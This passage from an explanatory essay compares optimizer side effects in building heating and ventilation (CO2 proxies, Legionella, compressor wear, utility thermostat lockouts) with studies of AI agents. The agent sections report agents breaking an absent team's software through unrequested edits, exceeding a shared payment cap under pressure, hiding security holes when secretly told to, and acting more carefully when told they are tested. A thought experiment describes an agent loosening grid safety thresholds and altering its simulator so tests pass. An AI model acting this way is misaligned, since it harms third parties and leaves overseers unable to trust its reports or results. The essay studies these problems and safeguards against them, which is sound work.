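Many such studies compare different buildings, which also differ in age, carpeting and the kind of work people do. In stronger studies, researchers change the ventilation in one building and ask the same people about their symptoms again, though the weather or workload may also have changed. Later reviews summarized in Berkeley Lab's *Ventilation Rates and Sick Building Syndrome Symptoms* reached similar conclusions, and two of them found benefits up to about 25 litres a second, roughly ten times the rate after 1973. It is well established that people in poorly ventilated offices have more symptoms, and ventilation is likely part of the reason. It remains unknown how much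 of the wave of complaints came from the cut in ventilation.

The incentive to cut ventilation remains. *Economic, Environmental and Health Implications of Enhanced Ventilation in Office Buildings* points out that building managers can reduce costs by ventilating less and have no similar incentive to protect health. A controller rewarded only for low energy use has the same incentive to ventilate less, and it acts on that incentive every five minutes.

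### Carbon dioxide as a stand-in for fresh air

Controllers usually protect air quality with a limit on carbon dioxide, because people breathe it out and sensors can measure it. Seppänen and colleagues give 800 and 1,000 parts per million (ppm) as typical ceilings. With 350 ppm outdoors, the figure they use, these correspond to 11.6 and 8.0 litres of outdoor air a second per seated person. Both pairs of numbers fit

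$$C \approx 350 + \frac{5200}{q}$$

where C is the steady concentration in ppm and q the outdoor air per person in litres a second. The old standard of 15 cubic feet a minute gives about 1,080 ppm by this formula. The reduced one gives about 2,500 ppm, so a ceiling of 1,000 would have ruled it out.

Carbon dioxide at these levels is probably harmless in itself. It serves as a proxy for the other pollutants people give off, but is less reliable for those from the building. Berkeley Lab warns that it may be a poor indicator of health risk where furnishings emit a lot of pollutants and few people are present.

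Suppose an office for 20 people has a new carpet, and only two people are at work. Keeping carbon dioxide within a 1,000 ppm limit requires 160 litres of outdoor air a second when the office is full and 16 when it holds two people. An energy optimizer will close the damper until the flow drops to 16 litres a second. The carpet still emits as much as before, so if ventilation is the only thing that removes the fumes, their concentration will settle ten times higher than at the full flow, while the carbon dioxide log records no violation.

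ASHRAE's current rule closes most of this gap by requiring some outdoor air for each person and some for each square metre of floor. In the Florida auditorium, the minimum with 175 people is about 0.92 kilograms of outdoor air a second, of which 0.17 is for the floor area regardless of attendance. Raman and colleagues made this minimum a constraint in both versions of their controller. It can conflict with the humidity limit, because on a humid night the required outdoor air brings in water that the coil has to remove.

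Researchers who use RL often make carbon dioxide a penalty instead. *Deploying deep reinforcement learning for low-level HVAC control in multi-zone buildings* (Savino, Razzano and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a simulated university building in Turin with four classrooms and a corridor. The controllers, which operated the dampers, fan and coil valve directly, used up to 17% less energy than ASHRAE's recommended control sequences and also did better on carbon dioxide. A new controller can improve air quality while saving energy if the old one ventilates at the wrong times.

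Few such results come from real buildings. In *AI-driven HVAC control optimisation for enhancing energy efficiency and indoor environmental quality* (July 2026), Otoo, Lu and colleagues found that only 8 of the 130 recent studies they surveyed had reached a field or testbed trial. Reported savings across the surveyed studies averaged 40%, far above the 15% that Khabbazi and colleagues found in reliable field tests of commercial buildings. Air-quality results from the same simulations deserve similar caution.

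### Warm water and Legionella

*Legionella* is a bacterium that lives in water systems and causes Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia. It multiplies between 25 and 42 °C and grows best at 35 °C, according to *Environmental Management of Legionella in Domestic Water Systems*. A common rule of thumb is therefore to store hot water above 60 °C.

That is hotter than anyone needs for a shower, and keeping water that hot is expensive. *Foresight 2035*, a perspective on the next decade of Legionella research, estimates that conventional water heating accounts for up to 17 to 39% of a building's energy costs. In a room at 20 °C, a tank at 45 °C loses 38% less heat than one at 60 °C. If an optimizer's only comfort limit is 40 °C at the tap, it will lower the tank's temperature towards the range in which the bacteria grow.

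Researchers have measured the effect of lower settings on *Legionella*, although in heaters set by people or experimenters rather than by optimizers. *Compromised Effectiveness of Thermal Inactivation of Legionella pneumophila in Water Heater Sediments* cites a survey that found *L. pneumophila*, the species responsible for most cases of the disease, in the sediment of 45% of domestic heaters set below 40 °C and 14% of those set higher. Households that choose a low setting may differ in other ways, such as how much water they use. Rhoads, Ji and colleagues (2015), in *Water heater temperature set point and water use patterns influence Legionella pneumophila*, avoided this problem with a controlled experiment at five settings from 39 to 58 °C, under three patterns of water use. They confirmed that temperature was critical to suppressing growth, both in the recirculating pipes and at the taps.

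None of these studies traces an infection to an optimizer, and bacteria in a tank don't necessarily make anyone sick. But lowering a water heater's setting can help bacteria grow whether a person or an optimizer does it. The study of heater sediments warns against switching heaters off at times of peak demand, as an optimizer does when electricity is expensive. It recommends a higher base temperature to compensate, and tanks designed to keep the water from settling into hot and cool layers.

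A limit on average temperature, like those used for comfort, would be a poor safeguard against bacteria in hot water. Ten hours at 35 °C followed by ten at 65 °C average 50 °C, but the bacteria can multiply during the first ten. European guidelines advise against leaving water between roughly 20–25 °C and 50–55 °C in any part of the system for any length of time. The optimizer therefore needs a hard constraint that covers the pipes as well as the tank, because a sensor in the tank can read 60 °C while the water in a rarely used branch is at 35 °C.

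Heat pumps sharpen the conflict between saving energy and controlling Legionella, because they use more electricity the hotter the water has to be. *Legionella in Hot Water Heat Pump (HWHP) Systems* describes research into ways to run below 60 °C safely, including filtering the incoming water and keeping stored water mixed. Either measure would change the right temperature limit, so a designer can't simply copy the limit from one building to another.

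### Water that cools by evaporating

Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water. Each litre carries away roughly 0.67 kWh, so a plant rejecting 800 kW of heat evaporates about 1,200 litres an hour. Some plants can also use dry coolers, which use no water but usually need more electricity. If the objective includes only electricity, an optimizer that can choose between the two will evaporate water whenever that saves power, even during a drought.

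The physics implies that an optimizer could save energy by using more water, but measured cases are harder to find. Meta's pilot reduced both water use and fan energy. Where water is metered, operators can easily address the risk by including the price of water in the objective or capping its use when supplies are short.

### Compressors, dampers and frozen coils

A controller that makes a decision every five minutes can start a compressor up to 144 times a day. At that rate, a compressor built for a hypothetical 100,000 starts would last less than two years. At 12 starts a day, the maximum under the two-hour limit in the chiller-plant trials, it would last about 23 years.

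A designer who penalizes compressor starts instead of limiting them has to put a price on each start. If the compressor costs $4,000, the price is 4 cents per start, or about 0.3 kWh at the Indiana house's electricity rate. The controller should switch the compressor off for a short break only if the break saves more than that. The estimate is crude, since a hot restart against high pressure does more damage than a gentle one, but it is better than a price of zero. The wear penalty in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* is another such price.

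Limits on how fast a setting may change are also common. They prevent sudden jumps but put no useful cap on the total movement that wears out a motor. In the Florida simulation, the outdoor-air share could move by at most 6 percentage points a minute, or 30 in each five-minute step. The damper could therefore go from closed to fully open in 20 minutes and back in another 20, which would let it open and close fully 36 times a day.

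If very cold outdoor air reaches a coil full of water, the coil can freeze and burst. Many commercial systems have a preheater to prevent this, and the conventional controller in the 2022 study by Raman and colleagues warmed any mixed air below 12.8 °C before it reached the cooling coil. Their MPC avoided preheating in cold regions by recirculating as much warm room air as it could, which saves energy and keeps the coil warm. An optimizer that cut the preheating without recirculating more air would also save energy, but the coil could freeze and burst.

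Real counts of starts and strokes under learned control are scarce, as are records of repair bills. Only 13 of the 104 field papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed report the costs of deployment, operation and maintenance or discuss related challenges. A compressor that failed a year after a trial would probably not appear in the literature.

### When a utility controls the thermostat

Some utilities pay households for permission to raise their air-conditioning setpoints for a few hours when the grid is short of power. In June 2021, during a week when power supply in Texas was tight, a programme called Smart Savers Texas remotely raised thermostat settings in some Houston-area homes, which became warmer. The families had enrolled in return for entry into a prize draw and could still turn the thermostat back down, but some said they hadn't known that anyone could change it remotely.

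On the afternoon of 30 August 2022, the utility Xcel Energy declared an energy emergency, and about 22,000 customers in Colorado were locked out of their thermostats for hours in hot weather. They had joined a programme that paid them a bill credit and normally let them override an adjustment.

In both cases, the programmes raised indoor temperatures by design, to reduce demand, and the customers had agreed to it. But the person who signed up may not be the one at home when the temperature rises, and few people read the emergency clause. An override protects anyone for whom the general limit is wrong, such as someone who is ill. A utility has good reason to remove it in an emergency, because if everyone overrides, the grid may fail and nobody will have air conditioning. A ceiling on the indoor temperature and an exemption for people at medical risk would keep most of the benefit to the grid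 while limiting the worst outcomes.

Remote thermostat control must also handle lost connections. Pergantis and colleagues lost seven of their 60 summer days to thermostat Wi-Fi problems. During the gaps, the manufacturer's online service kept repeating the last reading, which made it hard to notice that the thermostat was offline. If the connection fails just after a utility has raised the setpoint, the house could stay hot after the event ends. The team suggests storing the whole day's plan on the thermostat so that it can follow the plan without a connection.

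Another problem appears only when many thermostats act together. Suppose 20,000 air conditioners draw 3 kW each when running, and on a hot afternoon each runs half the time, at random moments. Together they draw about 30 MW. A utility raises all their setpoints for two hours, and demand falls. When the event ends, every house is too warm, so every air conditioner starts at once and demand jumps to 60 MW until the houses cool down.

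Cooling houses beforehand moves the peak in electricity demand to an earlier hour. In Indiana, the power-limiting controller typically cooled the house in the hot hours before 4 pm, when the air conditioner was least efficient. Its energy saving was somewhere between −5 and 10%, compared with 17 to 33% for the cost-reducing version, though it also ran on hotter days. This is harmless in one house, but across a whole city it would create a new peak at 3 pm. Limits inside each house can't prevent that, because every house would be within its own limits. The utility has to stagger the start and end times or cap total demand.

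### Which harms a longer list would have caught

For several of these harms, the knowledge needed to write the limit existed before the optimizer did.

| Harm | Where the knowledge already was | Limit that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Damp rooms | the 12.8 °C rule for supply air | humidity ceiling with a margin |
| Legionella | water-hygiene guidelines | minimum temperature in tank and pipes |
| Burst coils | the preheating rule | minimum air temperature at the coil |
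| Compressor wear | minimum run times | the same, or a price per start |
| Heavy water use | the water bill | a price or cap on water |

The other cases were discovered only in use. Pergantis and colleagues did not learn how humid the house really was until the tests had ended. Many Colorado customers discovered the emergency clause when their thermostats locked. Rebound peaks belong partly in both groups, because a grid engineer could predict them but a designer testing one house would never see one. Researchers similarly missed the heat that a controlled room draws from neighbouring rooms because they metered too small an area.

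In the table, a conventional rule or guideline often included the missing limit without identifying it as a limit. A designer can find out what such a rule was for before letting an optimizer drop it, which is easier than discovering its purpose after mould appears. The stated purpose may still not cover every harm the rule prevented. The old ventilation standard required 15 cubic feet a minute mainly to remove body odour, so an engineer who checked in 1973 would have learned that cutting the rate risked a smell, but not that it risked headaches.

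## Tests of side effects in general-purpose AI agents and the use of building methods there

Most general-purpose AI agents run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. Such an agent pursues its assigned goal by running programs, editing files, sending messages or spending money. The same agent might tidy a mailbox and later repair a hospital's booking system.

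The managers of a chiller plant could not finish their list of limits before the trial, although the controller had only 12 settings and 50 sensor readings. An agent with access to a computer's command line has no fixed set of settings. Whether its actions do harm also depends on the job and on facts outside the computer. Deleting a folder of old photographs may be what the user wanted, or it may destroy the only copy. A designer can forbid particular actions, but nobody can list in advance the possible harms of every job users will think of.

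### Penalizing change instead of listing harms

Impact measures penalize an agent for any change it makes to its surroundings, instead of relying on a list of specific harms. Researchers hope this will also cover harms nobody thought of. They developed the two best-known measures for simulated worlds small enough for a program to work through every possible state.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures change by what the agent can no longer bring about. The reachability of state y from state x is

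$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from x to y, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty compares the actual state s with the state b that would have followed if the agent had done nothing in that step. It averages the losses in reachability over all states:

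$$d(s;b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(b;y) - R(s;y),\; 0\big)$$

Suppose an agent has to free some disk space, and the disk holds one folder of photographs. The agent can do nothing, compress the folder, or delete it for good. Unpacking a compressed folder takes one step. With γ = 0.9, the figures are:

| Action | Reachability of "intact" | Of "compressed" | Of "deleted" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
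| Do nothing | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Compress | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |

Deleting costs 19 times as much as compressing, although the formula has no term for photographs.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary rewards. The reasoning is that an agent which stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has managed to write the right one down. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the reward as

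$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

Here a₀ is doing nothing, and Q_i is the most the agent could still earn under auxiliary reward i after taking the action. For the disk, let one auxiliary reward pay 1 for every step in which the photographs are intact and another pay 1 for every step with free space. With a discount of 0.9:

| Action | Main reward | Q for photographs | Q for free space | Penalty before λ |
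|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Compress | 0.8 | 9 | 10 | 0.11 |
| Delete | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.58 |

The agent deletes the folder if the weight λ is below about 0.4, compresses it if λ is between 0.4 and 7.6, and does nothing if λ is higher. The designer therefore has the same problem choosing λ as choosing the weight of a comfort penalty.

Designers who use auxiliary rewards also still have to write part of the list. Without the reward for photographs, compressing and deleting have the same penalty, so the agent deletes the folder at any weight below 9. Relative reachability similarly depends on what the program records as a state. If it records only the amount of free space, it has no record that a folder was deleted.

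Neither measure would have helped much with the most common harm in buildings, which is discomfort. A cold room can be warm again in three hours, so with γ = 0.99 per quarter-hour, the warm state still has a reachability of 0.89, and the agent receives almost no penalty for leaving occupants cold for an evening. Impact measures are better suited to lasting damage, such as a burst coil. Comparing the agent's actions with doing nothing also causes a problem in winter, because doing nothing means leaving the heating off, and the agent is then penalized for warming the house. A designer could use the conventional controller as the baseline instead, but a general-purpose agent seldom has one.

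Overman and Bayati add that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to set λ, gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs, and requires knowing the best achievable value for every auxiliary reward. Nobody can calculate those values for an agent working on real software.

### A fuel price for sparing animals

Researchers can test whether a language model avoids harm unprompted, rather than adding a penalty for harm. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models each run a pair of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. An autopilot steered the tractors. When an animal blocked the route, the autopilot stopped and let the model choose whether to drive over the animal, go around it, or leave the pasture. Driving over the animal used no extra fuel, while leaving the pasture used 12 units from a tank of about 200. Going around usually used 2 units,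 and in 22% of cases it used none.

The briefing never mentioned harming animals. One version said the crew's score depended on crops, teamwork and "morality", which it did not define. A neutral version left out morality. Each model played 30 shifts under each version. Hitting a rock used 10 units of fuel, so the rocks tested whether the models understood the controls. Every model avoided at least 99% of them.

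| Model | Animals driven over, morality briefing | Neutral briefing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

(The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8% under the morality briefing. Its neutral run was not comparable.)

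Sparing the animals hardly affected the harvest. Terra brought in more crops per shift than any other model while driving over 3 of the 712 animals it met. Under the neutral briefing, it drove over every animal it met. Like the heating controller whose only goal is energy, the model was able to avoid the harm, but its goal gave it no reason to.

The effect of the morality instruction also depended on unrelated parts of the briefing. The standard briefing included four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals. When Brazilek and colleagues removed them, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 18% to about 3% and Gemini's from 39% to about 4%. Replacing the lines with irrelevant text of the same length gave the same low rates, so the briefing's length was not the cause. A building controller's penalty for a Kelvin-hour is a number in the code, which adding a comment about the boiler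 doesn't change. A language model has no such number, and unrelated text can shift the trade-off it makes.

Naming the harm worked far better. When Brazilek and colleagues told the models that their score included the treatment of animals, Sonnet 5's rate dropped from 19.0% to 0.6% and Haiku's from 7.5% to 0.4%. As with chillers, the harm was fairly easy to prevent once it was explicitly listed.

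HarvestBench provides less evidence about harms that nobody has noticed, because the autopilot stopped at each animal, named it and quoted a price. All nine models took corn from the neighbour's field, where no prompt interrupted them, and the morality briefing made no significant difference. In an earlier test, models booked trips for travellers, and nothing pointed out the harm to animals. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the earlier one and worst in HarvestBench. A model may therefore respond well to harms that are pointed out but miss those that are not, or the reverse.

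### Favours that broke another team's software

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied harm to people outside the conversation. Two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared collection of code. Each could edit only its own files and had to ask a reviewer for changes to any others. After two warm-up tasks the reviewer stopped answering, which left one agent stuck. The other agent could edit the file that the stuck agent needed changed, but it was not told to help or rewarded for helping.

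Some of the files also mattered to a team absent from the exchange. On "trap" tasks, the obvious edit broke that team's service, but a safe alternative always existed. Across four models, agents did at least one such favour in 58.8% of runs, and 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks broke the absent team's service. The share of favours that did harm was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but reached 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash in one version of the test.

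The absent team is like a tenant whose heating bill rises because an optimizer cooled the flat next door. Choudhury and colleagues tested a penalty for harming that team, as well as two kinds of feedback after each round. When something broke, raw feedback listed the recently edited files, and causal feedback identified the code responsible. They ran each condition on 200 trap tasks with one model, GPT-6 Luna.

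| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Harmless favours per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 | 43 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 | 54 |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 | 61 |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 | 69 |

(The last two columns follow from the first two.)

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. It also reduced help overall by 7 percentage points, and the stuck agents finished correspondingly fewer tasks. A drop of that size on 200 tasks could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a fall in harm. Feedback reduced harm about as much, and the agents helped more often than before. With feedback, agents could see which earlier edit had broken something and choose a safer one next time, whereas penalised agents can also avoid the penalty by not helping.

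Both methods relied on automatic tests of the absent team's service, so someone had already identified the harm. Without such a test, the penalty would have been zero and there would have been no feedback about the harm.

Rules about actions gave a clearer result. When Choudhury and colleagues told the agents to send requests only to the reviewer, favours fell from 86% to 61% of tasks, but the share that did harm stayed at about 44%. Agents saw the requests in the shared channel and volunteered. When the researchers instead told each agent to edit only what its own task required, favours stopped, but stuck agents stayed stuck, even on tasks where help would have been harmless.

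Choudhury and colleagues prove that the own-task rule prevents all harm in their setting, provided that the reviewer approves only harmless changes and that edits within an agent's own task are harmless. The second condition can fail in a building, because a heating controller that adjusts only its own valves can still freeze a pipe.

### Stated limits under pressure to meet a target

In *EAIR* (2026), agents handled customer complaints for a simulated company. Together they were allowed to pay at most $40 in compensation per quarter, and each agent could approve up to $20 by itself. The agents exceeded the $40 cap in 48 of 60 runs with ten models. In 47 of those 48 runs, several agents had each made individually permitted payments. Thermostats that all restart at the end of a grid emergency cause the same kind of problem.

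In half of the runs, the agents faced strong pressure to meet performance targets, including warnings from a manager. Average payments were $71.96 in those runs and $62.83 under mild pressure, both well over the $40 cap. The agents met their service target only 7.3% of the time at either level of pressure, so the extra spending came with no better service. A payment system that kept a running total and refused any payment that would take it above $40 would have enforced the cap whatever the agents intended.

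*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that even the mild strain of longer tasks or unreliable tools made agents less likely to respect constraints when planning trips. Adherence to explicit user requirements, which the paper calls hard constraints, fell more than adherence to common-sense ones, yet the itineraries still looked workable. Unlike a hard constraint in model predictive control, which removes every plan that breaks it, a hard constraint in a prompt only describes what the user wants.

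Good behaviour without pressure is weak evidence of how an agent will behave under pressure. *CoffeeBench* (2026) observed no misconduct among agents that ran simulated coffee businesses simply to maximize profit, so it added a separate experiment with a target higher than the models had ever reached and a threat to replace them. The kind of pressure also matters. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) pairs each scenario with two prompts, one that orders a particular result and one that only mentions what is at stake, to separate obedience from the agent's own initiative. EAIR changed the wording, the consequences and the warnings together, so its $9 difference can't be attributed to any one of them.

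### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Overman and Bayati keep the general form of attainable utility preservation but change two parts of it. Scores q_i from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models, replace the values Q_i. The weight λ is no longer fixed. At each step the method picks the action with the highest

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|$$

where U is the agent's own rating of the action and a₀ is a cautious default. It then observes the loss ℓ, which is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, and updates the weight:

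$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

This is the rule from the Lausanne lecture hall with the sign reversed, so the agent becomes more cautious after a violation and slightly less cautious after each step without a violation.

If λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default, and the default never does harm, the average loss over the first n steps is at most

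$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

For example, if λ̄ is 3, the starting weight λ₀ is 0, η is 0.3 and α is 5%, the bound is 8.7% after 300 steps and 5.4% after 3,000. The bound holds whatever situations the agent meets, even if an opponent picks them.

To test the method, Overman and Bayati had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a minimal, a medium and a thorough fix for each of 300 real software bugs. The minimal fix was the default. Half the time, they secretly told the agent to hide a security hole in the thorough fix. Ten overseers running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored each fix after seeing it with a random sample of the project's files.

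| Permitted rate | Fixes with a security hole | Bugs solved | Bugs solved by a weighted coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal fix | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The violation rate stayed close to the target, as the theory predicts. The last column gives a baseline for judging how useful the overseers were. It is the expected result of choosing randomly between the minimal and the thorough fix, with the odds set to produce the same share of security holes. The method solved at most about one percentage point more of the bugs than random choice, or roughly three or four bugs in 300. The guarantee holds even with poor overseers because the method can always fall back on the default, but the agent then does little useful work.

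A violation budget is easier to track in a building, where a thermometer shows every quarter of an hour whether the lecture hall is too warm. Overman and Bayati knew which fixes contained a hole because they had asked for the holes themselves, but in real use somebody would have to find each one. They show that a bounded delay in finding holes adds only a small, shrinking term to the guarantee. A hole that nobody ever finds, however, counts as a success and lowers the weight.

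As in the lecture hall, a violation rate also doesn't measure severity. Shi and Jones could switch to Kelvin-hours because degrees and hours multiply into a sensible unit, but no such unit covers both a leaked password and a deleted database. The rule also uses up its allowed violations, since the weight keeps falling until something goes wrong. It is acceptable for a lecture hall to be slightly too warm 5% of the time, but a company would hardly want a security hole in 5% of its software updates. Overman and Bayati consider the method less suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring those separately.

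In a second test, agents played text adventure games in which people had labelled the unethical choices. Setting a default was also difficult, because these games often have no way of doing nothing. The test therefore used the action with the fewest violations as the default and counted only avoidable violations. With a permitted rate of 10%, the agent committed violations at 10.9% of steps in one game, compared with 21.5% without the method.

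### Language models running heating and cooling

Letting a language model run a building is the most direct test of transfer. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026 and judged none of the systems ready for routine use. Fifteen of the studies concerned control, and 12 of those ran only in simulation. The only field evidence came from one office, where a language model chose setpoints under human supervision for about seven and a half weeks and reportedly saved 47.9% of energy. That is about three times the average saving in reliable field tests of commercial buildings, so the result would need a longer trial, and preferably a second building, to be convincing.

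*Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) reports both air quality and energy use in a simulation of four office zones in Tokyo over five summer days. Every five minutes, GPT-5, which had no training on the building, read the temperatures and carbon dioxide levels as text and set four room dampers, the outdoor-air damper, the cooling valve and the fan. The rooms were supposed to stay between 25 and 27 °C and below 1,000 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide.

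Over three runs, GPT-5 used 6.8 to 7.4% less electricity than a good rule-based controller, but it also brought in less outdoor air and exceeded the carbon dioxide limit more often. A conventional reinforcement learning policy trained in the same simulator saved 4.5% and did better than the rule-based controller on both temperature and carbon dioxide. Some of GPT-5's extra saving probably came from ventilating less, as building managers did to save energy after 1973.

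The prompt may have caused part of the problem. In early runs with a single target of 1,000 ppm, GPT-5 held the rooms near 900 ppm. Shioda and colleagues then added a separate upper limit of 1,050 ppm to the prompt, which was looser than the limit they used for scoring. The rule-based controller aimed for 950 ppm to keep a margin. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and they might balance the limits better.

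The simulated equipment never received a command outside its permitted range, because ordinary software clipped every command first. This protection works the same way with any model. Keeping observed conditions within limits, however, depends on predicting what a command will do. The smaller model gpt-oss-20b predicted temperature and carbon dioxide unreliably both before and after the team trained it. Of its 12,800 answers during training, 4.8% were invalid or cut off, and each of those would have needed a fallback in a live building.

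Shioda and colleagues also ran into a version of the fault that Luo and colleagues had found in their chiller networks. They checked a learned estimate of how good each command was against full simulations. Across 470 commands the correlation was 0.9995, yet the estimate picked the best command in only 7 of 30 situations. It had learned which situations were good but much less about which command was better within a situation, and only the latter helps a controller choose.

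Neubauer and colleagues conclude that prompts alone cannot enforce limits on comfort, setpoints or equipment. They recommend three methods that building engineers already use: software that enforces the constraints, independent sensors to detect problems, and a hard-coded fallback controller. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) uses software-enforced constraints for language-model agents that water and fertilize a simulated wheat field over 241 days. One agent proposes an action, another can change the amount, and a fixed program then checks that the action is valid and within its limits. The agents still decide whether the crop needs fertilizer.

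### Checks, margins and fallbacks for other agents

Supporters of using building methods on general-purpose AI agents can point out that these methods never relied on the optimizer to avoid harm on its own. A program that blocks forbidden commands works equally well whether the commands come from a neural network or a language model, and it prevents some harm even if the list of forbidden commands is incomplete.

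Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, extend such checks to office work. Each tool in their simulated office has a label showing whether it only reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible, such as deleting a file, sending an email or making a payment. Before using any irreversible tool, the agent must propose the action and wait for the user to confirm, so the rule works without a list of reasons why a deletion might be harmful. On the test tasks, an untrained model deleted or sent something 94 times without confirmation. Training made the model follow the rule more often with familiar tools, but the improvement carried over only partly to new ones, which is a reason to put the rule in software outside the model.

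However, the declarations are only as reliable as the people who write them. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools in which such labels were common but too coarse to show what a call does. A label also describes the action, not its consequences. The edits that broke the absent team's service, for example, were ordinary, correctable changes. A command line can run any program, so the whole tool would have to be labelled "irreversible" and the user would have to confirm every command. The designer can remove the command line, but the agent then does fewer of the jobs that made it useful.

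Pessimism under uncertainty is harder to transfer to AI agents than a check on commands. The chiller controller rejected a command if its ten networks disagreed too much about the resulting temperature. A panel of overseers can do the same for an agent, but ten copies of the same small model may all miss the same problem. Safety margins are also harder to apply, because an engineer can aim for water one degree colder than the limit, but an action like deleting a file has no scale on which to leave a margin. The agent can still stop and ask a person when the overseers disagree, which works as long as it doesn't ask so often that people approve everything without reading.

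Critics also argue that general-purpose agents have few sensors for what matters. A building has thermometers in most rooms, but nothing comparable records whether an email humiliated its recipient. This is less of a problem for software, where automatic tests can run after every edit. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, feedback from such tests roughly halved the share of favours that did harm. But tests can miss harm to people whose interests they don't cover.

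A fallback controller needs a safe action to fall back on. Stopping to ask is good enough for many office tasks, but it is a poor choice halfway through moving a database. The default action also needs to be chosen carefully. In HarvestBench, the game treated an unreadable answer as a decision to drive on, so a formatting error could kill an animal in 0.2% of replies. Making the tractor swerve by default would have prevented this, using 2 units of fuel.

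Irreversible acts are a bigger obstacle, because a cold house can be reheated but a published password can't be made secret again. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) study what an agent should do after prevention has failed. They built 50 tasks that begin with harm already done, such as exposed personal data or lost files, and trained a model of people's preferences to choose between recovery plans. Human judges preferred the recoveries made with this model to those of the unaided agent. But the method assumes the harm has already been detected, and people often disagreed about which plan was best (an agreement score of 0.15, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Backups and delayed sending are simpler measures that make some otherwise irreversible acts reversible for a while.

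Unlike a heating controller, a language model may recognize that it is being tested. When Brazilek and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 that it was in an evaluation, but not what they were measuring, the share of animals it drove over fell from 19.0% to 10.1%. Haiku's rate did not change significantly. A short trial of such an agent can therefore overstate how careful it will be in ordinary use, which is a worse problem than short building trials missing frosts and heatwaves. Engineers can address this with a safety interlock, which works whether or not the agent believes it is being watched, as long as the agent cannot change the interlock.

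### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a thought experiment in which a power company has a coding agent maintain the software that runs its grid. The company rewards the agent for reducing outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid now looks more reliable than ever but is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

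A designer could forbid both tricks once somebody had thought of them. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to exclude in advance. They consider objectives that are fixed and reward only outcomes, and ask how much information about people's true preferences such an objective must contain to be safe in the hands of a very capable agent. Their lower bound, in bits, is

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2\big), \qquad D(a\|b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

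V† is the value below which they call the result catastrophic. V̄ and σ̄ are the average and the spread of the true value when a very capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal, and they expect both to be close to zero. The last quantity, p, is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If p is small, the objective has to rank many alternatives correctly, because the agent may be unable to reach the best ones.

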